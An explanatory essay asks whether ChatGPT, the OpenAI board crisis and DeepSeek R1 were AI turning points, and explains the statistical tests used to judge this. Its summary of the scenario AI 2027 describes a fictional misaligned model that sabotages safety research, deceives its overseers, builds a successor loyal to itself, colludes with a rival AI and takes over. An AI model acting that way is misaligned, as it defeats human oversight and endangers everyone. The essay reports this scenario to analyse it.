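# Were Recent AI Events Turning Points? ChatGPT, the OpenAI Board Crisis and DeepSeek R1

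## Turning points in AI scenarios and how to recognise one

A turning point is an event without which later developments would have taken a lastingly different course. Scenarios about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often include one, such as a vote, discovery or release that determines how the rest of the story goes. Commentators have also described real events as turning points, above all the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the board crisis at its maker, OpenAI, a year later, and the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

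All three events concern language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from roughly an internet's worth of writing. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. AI labs are the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and DeepSeek is a Chinese lab.

### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

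*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional American lab called OpenBrain almost month by month from mid-2025. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI help. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership starts to centralise the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A month later, Agent-3 writes code better than any human. By June OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every month, and by September, with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at work, it makes about a year of progress every week.

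Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones the company tried to train into it. The safety team has only circumstantial evidence of this. The model gets better at some safety research tasks when the team adds random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging them, and probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

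At this point the text splits and the reader picks an ending. A branch point here means the moment in a written scenario when one decision or event determines which ending follows.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the American government's trust and later strikes a secret bargain with its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the AI that results from this bargain kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then builds weaker systems whose reasoning humans can read, and develops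 stronger ones from those. The President merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, and a treaty with China follows in July 2028. Although this is the hopeful ending, it leaves a small committee in charge of superhuman machines. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode on the team's later work, sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

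With a 6–4 margin, two members changing their minds would reverse the outcome, which makes this an especially clear case of a few people determining the course of history.

Yet even within the story, the vote is less decisive than its position suggests. In the race ending, China offers large concessions in November 2027, a month after the vote, in exchange for a pause, and the President turns them down. The narrator says December 2027 was the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control, and the characters spend it celebrating a boom. The slowdown ending also needs several further decisions to go well. The authors chose to divide the text at the vote because of how they wrote it. By their account, they finished the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote another branch from roughly the same premises to show how things could go better.

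### What the authors claim for the plot

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy, but they also describe the scenario as "one of many possible futures". They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and explored many other branches. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms humans across the board, though their median dates were somewhat later. They thought the last stretch of the story could run up to five times slower or faster than they wrote it. They do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the piece a "work of fiction", as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and that is partly what Kokotajlo and colleagues set out to write.

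The branch also comes late, when AI does most AI research, and the scenario depends on that timing. At fifty times the normal speed, two months of work amount to more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A short delay can then decide who leads, and a choice about one model can decide what designs the next. Conditions were nothing like this in 2022, 2023 or early 2025. So if real events in those years turn out to have had slow and scattered effects, that is evidence against expecting turning points in ordinary times, but only weak evidence against the late branch point in *AI 2027*.

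The scenario makes many predictions that can already be checked. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has graded it repeatedly by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while scores on a standard programming test had lagged.

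By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to 70–90%. The group calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, a lab would reach an "automated coder" in mid-2027, meaning an AI so useful that the lab would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made engineers at the leading labs about twice as fast at coding. The group thought its early-2026 chapter on coding automation had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", seemed to be wrong, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or backed them as the chapter described.

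The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, and the figure depends heavily on the choice of measures. The scenario has been most accurate where it extended a trend and less accurate where it had a government make one big decision. It also overstated how far ahead a single company would be. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, whereas in February the group estimated the real gap between the top American labs at zero to two months. This matters for the committee's decision, because a vote to stop at one lab changes much less if two others are a few weeks away from the same model. The group evidently saw the problem, since its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two rivals only one month behind.

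The Centre for Future Generations also offers a set of AI scenarios with two endings each, including one in which progress stalls. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what Kokotajlo's team would like to happen, again depends heavily on one event, a deal between the major powers for a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

### A climax without a choice, and change without a climax

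*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) told a similar story a year before *AI 2027*, but with a different kind of turning point. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on safety at OpenAI and, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He therefore had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast.

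Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add about another half, for a total gain of tenfold a year. He also counts what he calls "unhobbling" gains, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. The four years from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a bright high-school student. He argues that the same trends would bring a second jump of that size by 2027 and that AGI by then is "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, into a year or less.

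At that stage the US government steps in. Aschenbrenner expects some form of state AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the endgame taking place inside a secure government facility. The project concentrates power as much as the OpenBrain committee does, but Aschenbrenner treats it as inevitable and leaves open only whether it will be a good one. If he is right, removing any particular official or meeting from the story would change the details, but the project would still happen.

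His record so far resembles that of *AI 2027*. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) checked his predictions as of May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may still be right about the project.

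In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the shape of both stories. They compare AI to electricity or the internet, and expect its effects to be large but slow to arrive. Their argument depends on separating three stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion is the long process in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. In slides drawn from the essay, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention and a code editor with AI built in as an example of an innovation, with diffusion beginning when individuals use such tools to make simple apps for themselves. Each stage has its own pace. According to a summary of the essay, diffusion in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators move at their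 own speed.

On this view, the world would not suddenly change when AI reached some level of ability, and even AGI would not be a milestone. If AI improved suddenly in a laboratory, hospitals, courts and firms would still have to adopt it. The two authors also apply this reasoning to news they might have welcomed. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls this strange. People who became more sceptical because of one weak release were still basing their view on a single release.

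One objection is that the slow stages may speed up. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner expect acceleration to come from labs using their own AI to do research, which doesn't require hospitals or courts to adopt anything. Past events cannot settle this dispute about the future, but they can show which view fits the years in which both sides were making their forecasts.

### Three events that people hailed as decisive

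OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot on 30 November 2022, and by March 2023 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, was saying that AI had reached its "iPhone moment". On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within five days, and the *New York Times* published a Kevin Roose column headlined "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now". On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, with weights that anyone could download. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026, can serve as a later check on any pattern these three events suggest.

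Such phrases combine several claims. Calling something an iPhone moment means at least that it was big, that it started something, and that people could tell. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so it helps to ask five separate questions about each event.

### Five tests for a turning point

**Did a measured trend break at the event?** A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a measured series. Suppose a café has been gaining ten customers a week for a year. The owner puts up a new sign, gains ten customers the next week, and credits the sign, but the café was already growing at that rate. Only a jump above the old trend, or faster growth afterwards, would suggest that the sign had an effect, and even then the cause might be a rival café closing that week. Statistical methods exist for telling a real break from chance and from coincidence.

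**Would the consequences have come soon anyway?** An event matters less if something else would soon have had the same effect. Counterfactual dependence is the degree to which later developments would not have happened, or not as soon, without the event. It varies with the outcome in question. For example, if one lab had not released a popular chatbot, another might have done so within the year. Chatbots in general would then depend little on the first release, while the first lab's market position might depend on it almost entirely. This is usually the hardest of the five tests because nobody can observe what would have happened without the event. The best evidence tends to be what competitors were already working on.

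**Were the consequences concentrated or diffuse?** Concentrated consequences come soon after the event and run mainly through a few actors or decisions, while diffuse ones are spread over many actors, places and years, with no single decision behind most of them. If a landlord evicts every tenant in a building on one day, the consequences are concentrated. If tenants leave a street one by one over ten years as rents rise, they are diffuse. Diffuse consequences can be just as large, but they are harder to steer because no one person could have prevented them. The test concerns the consequences, not the event, so a product release decided by a handful of managers can still have diffuse consequences if its effects depend on what millions of people do with the product.

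**Did the effects last?** A large change can be temporary. When heavy snow closes a school for a week, attendance falls to zero but is back to normal by the next month. If the council closes the school for good, families move and the bus routes change. Lasting effects may not appear in any data series. A change in who runs a company or which law is in force may matter more than a share price that falls on Monday and recovers by summer. For recent events the answer is provisional, and for Claude Mythos it can cover only months.

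**Did participants know at the time?** People miss turning points and also declare false ones, so loud opinion at the time is poor evidence either way. A married couple may have thought little of the party where they met three years before the wedding, and someone who announces on New Year's Day that life will be different may have changed nothing by February. Recognition still matters, because a committee can only choose well at a fateful moment if its members have some idea that they are in one.

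An event can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a town's only cinema closes after years of losing its audience to streaming. Ticket sales drop to zero and stay there, one owner makes the decision, and everybody in town knows what it means. But the closure changes very little, because the cinema would have run out of money by the spring anyway. Now suppose a teacher lends a pupil a chemistry book, and the pupil becomes a chemist. The pupil's career depends on that book, even though no statistic changes and neither of them notices anything at the time.

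By the definition at the start, a turning point must have lasting consequences that would not have happened otherwise. A trend break is evidence of such consequences, but not proof. In the committee scene in *AI 2027*, a few people who know roughly what is at stake make one decision, and everything follows from it. The definition does not require that concentration or recognition, so a real event could permanently change the course of AI without resembling that scene.

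## How to test whether an event changed a trend

The effect of an event is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers estimate what would have happened from the rest of the stock market, the same series before the event, or a similar group that the event did not affect, for example. They can also repeat the test on dates with no event to see how often it falsely finds an effect.

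### Event studies

An event study measures how far a price moved beyond what was normal for that day. The researcher takes a stretch of ordinary trading before the event and estimates how the stock usually moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a finance paper on changes in index eligibility, uses the trading days from 250 to 30 before the event. The abnormal return is whatever the usual relationship leaves unexplained:

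abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is the percentage by which the stock tends to move when the market moves 1%, and alpha is its usual return on a day when the market is flat.

For example, an invented chip maker has an alpha of 0.02% a day and a beta of 1.5. On the day a rival announces a cheaper product, the market falls 2% and the chip maker's shares fall 8%. Given the market's fall, the shares would normally have returned 0.02 + 1.5 × (−2) = −2.98%, so the abnormal return is −8 − (−2.98) = −5.02%. If the stock's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.8%, this one is 2.8 standard deviations below zero, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

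The next day the market gains 1% and the shares gain 3%, an abnormal return of +1.48%. This brings the two-day total to −3.54%. Two-day returns are also noisier than one-day returns, with a standard deviation of about 2.5%, so measuring the same announcement over two days gives a result only 1.4 standard deviations from zero.

A short window can miss the effect of news that leaked early or that investors took a week to react to, while a long one also picks up the effects of other news. Subtracting the market's return can remove part of the effect if the rival's announcement itself pushed the market down, which is a risk when AI companies make up a large share of the index.

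Researchers can only estimate a stock's beta, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the resulting error grows with the size of the market's move. The error hardly matters on a quiet day, but during the 2008 crisis the market moved by more than 6% on several of the days that Daron Acemoglu and colleagues had used to study the value of political connections to the next Treasury Secretary. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu replaced the formula with a portfolio of other stocks that had tracked the connected firms before the event, the large effect disappeared. The error also accumulates over time. If the market returns 6% a year, getting beta wrong by 0.1 produces a false effect of about 1.8% over three years. They still consider the standard method reliable for short windows and many events whose timing is as good as random. It is much less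 reliable for a single event on a turbulent day, which describes most AI news that makes headlines.

Pooling many events helps because different news coincides with each one. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looked at US government bonds around 30 dates on which four leading labs released models. Long-term yields, the annual returns that bonds offer at their current price, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. An MIT Sloan article on the research noted that one release happened around the time Silicon Valley Bank failed. A study of that release alone could hardly have separated the effects of the two events.

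Even so, the result depends on the window. With 15 trading days on each side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after a correction for testing many kinds of bond at once. With 30 days on each side, it was 0.132. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the event had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 days before the releases. Early access may explain this, since the evaluation group METR received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, but another cause that happened to precede the releases would produce the same pattern.

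The result also depends on which events a researcher counts. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study to open models, whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Bond yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average over all of them was roughly zero.

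### Interrupted time series

Most consequences of an AI release have no share price. For a monthly count of patents, job advertisements or hospital admissions, researchers can extend the trend from before the event and compare it with what followed. In the standard model of an interrupted time series,

Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·(T − T0)·X

Y is the outcome, T is time in months, and T0 is the time of the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β1 is the monthly slope before the event, β2 is the sudden jump at the event, and β3 is the change in slope after it.

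Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrated the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of data on hospital admissions for acute heart problems. Earlier research suggested that the heart risks of passive smoking fade quickly, so they expected an immediate drop and left the change in slope out of the model. Admissions fell by 11%, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate.

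Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini originally used T·X in place of (T − T0)·X, which changes what β2 measures. They corrected the equation in a corrigendum (2020). Suppose a series grows by 10 a month until the event in month 24 and by 15 a month from then on, without any jump. β2 should be zero, but the original equation gives −120 because its β2 measures the gap between the two lines at month 0, two years before the event.

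The method can distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth, which matters for turning points because a jump may fade while the effect of faster growth accumulates. But it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the event, and its estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened at about the same time. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a more sensitive test for heart damage since 2000. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 59 months contain less information than 59 independent observations, and a researcher who ignores this will be too confident.

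Slow effects are even harder to test. Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that lung cancer would have been a poor outcome for judging the smoking ban, because it develops after a long delay that varies from person to person. They also advise choosing between a jump, a new slope and a delayed change before looking at the outcome data. Someone who tries all of them and keeps the best fit will mistake random variation for an effect.

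### Hinges with an unknown date

Sometimes the date is itself in question. A hinge fit estimates it from the data:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until time τ, so the line has slope b before τ and slope b + c after it. With a = 10, b = 2, c = 3 and τ = 20, the line passes through 40 at t = 15 and 50 at t = 20, then reaches 75 at t = 25, where the old trend would have given 60. To find τ, a computer fits the line once for each candidate date, adds up the squared errors and keeps the date with the smallest total.

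This procedure returns a date whether or not anything happened. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025), a guide to tests for unknown break dates, explains that these tests use the largest statistic over all the candidate dates, so the usual significance thresholds do not apply. In his lecture *Structural Breaks* (2012), the econometrician Bruce Hansen tested whether a seven-parameter model of US economic growth had changed at some point between 1960 and 2011. The threshold for significance at the 1% level was about 18.5 for a date named in advance, but 26.72 for a search over all dates. His largest statistic was 27, which just passed, with a p-value of 0.008. However, the standard formula finds too many breaks in small samples, and when he calculated the p-value from simulated data with no break, it rose to 0.106.

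The estimated date can also be very uncertain. Hansen's best-fitting date was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while a more conservative one gave 1981 to 2011, which starts after the best-fitting date. He also recommends ruling out dates in the first and last 15% of the series, because a few observations at either end can produce a misleading result. For a monthly series from January 2020 to November 2026, this rule excludes roughly the last year, including the preview of Claude Mythos.

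Smooth curves cause a different problem. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) shows that if a series accelerates continuously, a break test with enough data will reject a straight line and estimate a break date, even though nothing happened on that date. A rejection means only that the rate of change was not constant. This problem often arises with AI data, much of which grows exponentially. A quantity that doubles every year will show a break on an ordinary scale but not on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line.

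### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can remove the effect of confounding events if those events affect both groups equally. The researcher subtracts the comparison group's change from the affected group's change. Suppose a programming forum falls from 1,000 posts a day to 700 after a chatbot appears, while a similar forum in a country without access to the chatbot falls from 500 to 450. The first lost 30% and the second 10%, so the estimated effect is a loss of 20 percentage points, or about 200 posts a day on the first forum. In counts, the forums lost 300 and 50 posts a day, so the estimate is a loss of 250. Groups of different sizes generally cannot follow parallel trends in both percentages and counts, so the researcher has to decide which assumption is more plausible.

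*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used this design on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The comparison group included the site's Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. It also included two mathematics forums, because the first ChatGPT was bad at mathematics. Activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to these sites. If some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions, their forums lost posts too, and the estimate understates ChatGPT's effect.

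*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied the method to the discussion site Reddit and ruled out any decline above 3.4% in posts that sought information. It cited the published estimate for Stack Overflow, a 25% decline. Both results can be right, because ChatGPT may have replaced a site for technical answers without replacing conversation. A researcher who studied only one site would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

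The design assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event. Nobody can check this for the period after the event, but if the gap was already widening beforehand, the assumption may be wrong. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) reports that headers and other formatting typical of ChatGPT became more common after its release on sites with a lot of code. But the use of headers had started to diverge before the release, and a change in the length of answers continued a trend that began in 2019. The assumption gets harder to believe over several years, because the groups drift apart for many other reasons, so this method also works poorly for slow effects.

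### Placebo dates

Researchers can repeat a test on placebo dates, when no event occurred, to see how unusual the real result is. If they find a break at the release of ChatGPT but equally large breaks in half of all other months, the break is weak evidence that the release changed the trend. The p-value is the share of all tested dates, including the event date, that gave a result at least as extreme as the one on the event date.

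Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real list, because the labs released far more models in 2025 than in 2023 and the bond market behaved differently from year to year. In a second test, they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This preserves the spacing of the releases, which matters if labs time their releases in response to each other. The second test is more demanding and uses fewer releases, and the p-value for the 15-day window rose from 0.039 to 0.080.

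Comparing an event with placebo dates guards against mistaking chance for an effect, but it doesn't rule out confounding. If a bank fails in the same week as a release, the comparison will correctly show that the week was unusual, but not why. The test also needs enough placebo dates, all free of the event's own effects.

### Four milestones and eight placebo months

*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT's release was a turning point by comparing it with placebo months. It combined US patent documents on AI, sorted into eight fields, with American Google searches for 20 AI-related terms from 2014 to 2023. Its model forecasts both and estimates the links between them. For each month of 2022, the researchers took the 12 months before and the 12 months after, fitted one model to the whole period, then fitted separate models to the two halves. If something changed in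 that month, the separate models should predict better than the single model.

Four of the months contained a milestone: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight served as placebos. The joint score puts the improvements in the patent and search forecasts on a common scale and adds them together. A positive score favours a break.

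| Month of 2022 | Milestone | Patent forecasts | Search forecasts | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | none | 10.29 | −0.044 | 0.358 |
| April | DALL-E 2 | 4.51 | −0.023 | 0.130 |
| March | none | 1.66 | −0.039 | −0.077 |
| September | none | −5.75 | 0.011 | −0.145 |
| October | AI Bill of Rights | −47.71 | 0.028 | −1.656 |
| June | none | −37.01 | −0.054 | −2.111 |
| January | none | −39.88 | 0.039 | −2.232 |
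| July | none | −72.43 | 0.010 | −2.980 |
| August | Stable Diffusion | −94.65 | 0.003 | −3.130 |
| December | none | −127.85 | 0.038 | −3.414 |
| November | ChatGPT | −99.10 | 0.014 | −3.711 |
| May | none | −165.09 | 0.036 | −7.498 |

A placebo month, February, ranked first, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12. The average scores were nearly the same, at −2.09 for the milestones and −2.26 for the placebos. Rafe and Das write that no milestone reached the top three, but by their scores DALL-E 2's month was second. They conclude that the data show no robust break at any milestone.

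The conclusion is fair, but this test could hardly have led to a different one for ChatGPT. Even if ChatGPT's month had ranked above all eight placebos, the p-value would have been 1/9, or 0.11, which is still not significant. The four milestones as a group could have reached significance, since the probability that they would fill the top four places by chance is 1 in 495. But one of the four is a non-binding White House document, and it would have had to mark a break too.

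The placebo months are also contaminated. December 2022 counts as a month when nothing happened, even though it was the first full month in which anyone could use ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November. The windows for neighbouring months share 23 of their 24 months of data, and all twelve windows include December 2022.

The patent data are a bigger problem. Rafe and Das date patents by publication, and the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Most applications published in 2023 were therefore filed before ChatGPT's release and could not have been affected by it. Yet ChatGPT's month ranked near the bottom because of the patent forecasts. On the search forecasts alone, it ranked fifth, with a small improvement. The search measure was also a poor choice for this purpose, because it uses only the component that tracks general interest in AI. The surge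 of interest in generative AI shows up mainly in a component that Rafe and Das left out.

One result does point towards ChatGPT, as the total shift in the estimated links between patents and searches was largest around its launch. Rafe and Das tracked this number as a diagnostic and did not include it in the score. Making it the main result now would be a mistake, because when several measures are available, one of them will often peak at an interesting month. The study is weak evidence against an abrupt change in 2022, and it has almost no bearing on whether ChatGPT changed what companies did over the following years.

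### Why a market reaction is a change in expectations

Share and bond prices respond to events within hours or days, which makes them attractive for dating an event's effect. But a price reflects what investors expect an asset to pay in future, discounted to the present. Andrews and Farboodi show that, over a short window, the change in price is approximately the change in that expectation.

The size of the price change therefore depends on what investors believed beforehand. Suppose a drug company will be worth $100 million if the regulator approves its drug and $50 million if not, and investors put the chance of approval at 60%. The company trades at $80 million. It is worth $50 million more with approval than without it, but approval raises the price by only $20 million. If investors had been certain of approval, the price would not have moved. So a decisive event can leave prices unchanged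 if everyone expected it, and even a minor event can cause a crash if it surprises people.

The same movement can also have several explanations, and the bond data are not enough to tell which is right. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, lower bond yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption, or think extreme outcomes such as catastrophe or unlimited abundance are less likely. But yields could also fall because AI enriches wealthy people who save a lot, or because it improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer.

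The fall in AI stocks after DeepSeek R1 is evidence about what investors thought in January 2025, and investors can be wrong. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports the fall as raw returns rather than a causal effect. Testing whether demand for chips changed requires data on orders and deliveries over the following years.

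## The release of ChatGPT and what followed in companies, markets and work

When OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, most of its technology was already months or years old. OpenAI (2022) said that day that the chatbot came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The company had adapted it to conversation with much the same methods it had used on an earlier model, InstructGPT.

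### What was new on 30 November 2022

The main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human trainers first write conversations in which they play both the user and the assistant, and the model learns to imitate them. Trainers then rank several answers to the same message, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. For ChatGPT, OpenAI collected new conversations and mixed them with the InstructGPT data, which it rewrote as dialogue.

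Programmers got access to a closely related model in the same week as ChatGPT. VentureBeat covered the two releases together because both models had learned from human feedback. Competitors also had chatbots, but the public could not use DeepMind's Sparrow, and Google allowed only limited tests of LaMDA. Sparrow, which DeepMind had recently introduced, had also learned from human feedback and, unlike ChatGPT, could look things up on the internet, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. LaMDA had convinced one of Google's researchers that it was sentient.

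ChatGPT was new in that anyone with an account could type a question and get an answer for free. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about two years to reach a million subscribed users, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022). ChatGPT reached a million in five days. The widely quoted figure of 100 million users within two months is less certain, because analysts at the bank UBS estimated it from web traffic. A year after the launch, OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users, according to Daily Maverick's *The Year ChatGPT Changed Almost Everything*, and by October 2025 the company claimed 800 million.

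The launch also made AI a subject of general conversation. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million people in 117 countries posted in the first two months. The tone became more critical, mainly because sceptics joined in, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. People in programming and mathematical jobs tended to tweet about ChatGPT earlier and more favourably than people who write for a living.

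Companies adopted the technology much more slowly than individuals did. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) cites US Census surveys of businesses with at least 250 employees. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by the third quarter of 2025 the share had reached only 12%. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, including firms that were only experimenting. Of the firms using it, 31% had already seen productivity gains. The French and American questions are too different to compare directly, but both surveys suggest that large changes inside firms came years after the launch, if at all.

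### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Some consequences did come quickly, at a handful of companies. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google already had, so the main change was Google's willingness to release something that made embarrassing mistakes. Google would very likely have released a chatbot eventually, but without ChatGPT it would have had the same model and the same reasons to wait, so Bard probably came out when it did because of ChatGPT.

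Microsoft's investment is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would put billions more into OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. But it had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's computers. In October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two companies were in advanced talks about further investment. ChatGPT's success may have raised the price or sped up the deal, but the companies were already moving toward one.

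In February 2023 Microsoft also added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training the previous August and released under its own name in March. This is perhaps the best evidence of what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI would still have had a considerably better model already trained and a partner that owned a search engine, so the public would probably have had access to a capable chatbot within months.

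Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that changed course. It said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It began to offer Claude once the best public models were closer to Claude's level, and ChatGPT accounted for much of that change. But any strong public release, including GPT-4, would have removed Anthropic's reason for waiting, so ChatGPT may have brought Claude's release forward by only a few months.

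After ChatGPT's release, investors put more than $21 billion into generative AI start-ups in the first nine months of 2023, compared with just over $5 billion in all of 2022, according to PitchBook figures published in Daily Maverick. Much of it came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft's reported $10 billion deal, which was under discussion before the launch, makes up nearly half the 2023 total if PitchBook counted it in full. Even without that deal, nine months of funding was more than double the total for 2022. By the end of 2023 the public could choose between Bard, Claude, Pi, Grok and Amazon's Q. Regulators had held hearings, and schools had banned ChatGPT and then allowed it again. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, called the year "an inflection point in AI" but "not the only one".

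### Share prices and programmers' questions

Investors seem to have revalued companies within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) examined which firms employed people whose work generative AI could do. They started with 19,265 job tasks, of which 14% were directly exposed to the technology and another 22% indirectly, according to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova. They then calculated each firm's exposure from its mix of occupations and built a hypothetical portfolio that buys the most exposed firms and bets against the least exposed.

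That portfolio gained 5% in the two weeks after the release. An earlier version, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (2024), put the gain at 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% compounded over ten trading days. The gain was larger at firms that owned a lot of data and was distinct from any effect of selling AI products. The firms' later hiring and profits were consistent with investors having expected them to replace labour with software. Not every exposed firm gained, though. The first version's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and firm values* (2023), reports wide variation across and within industries.

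But other news also moved prices in those two weeks. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, signalled that interest rates would soon rise more slowly, and the bank announced its next rate decision on 14 December. If firms that mostly employ office workers respond differently to interest rates from firms that mostly employ builders and waiters, some of the 5% was due to interest-rate news rather than ChatGPT.

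Raw share prices are an even worse guide to ChatGPT's effect. In the months after the launch, Nvidia gained 150%, which commentators attributed to demand for AI chips. Meta gained 142% over the same period, as the UCLA Anderson Review noted, but it was recovering from a long slump.

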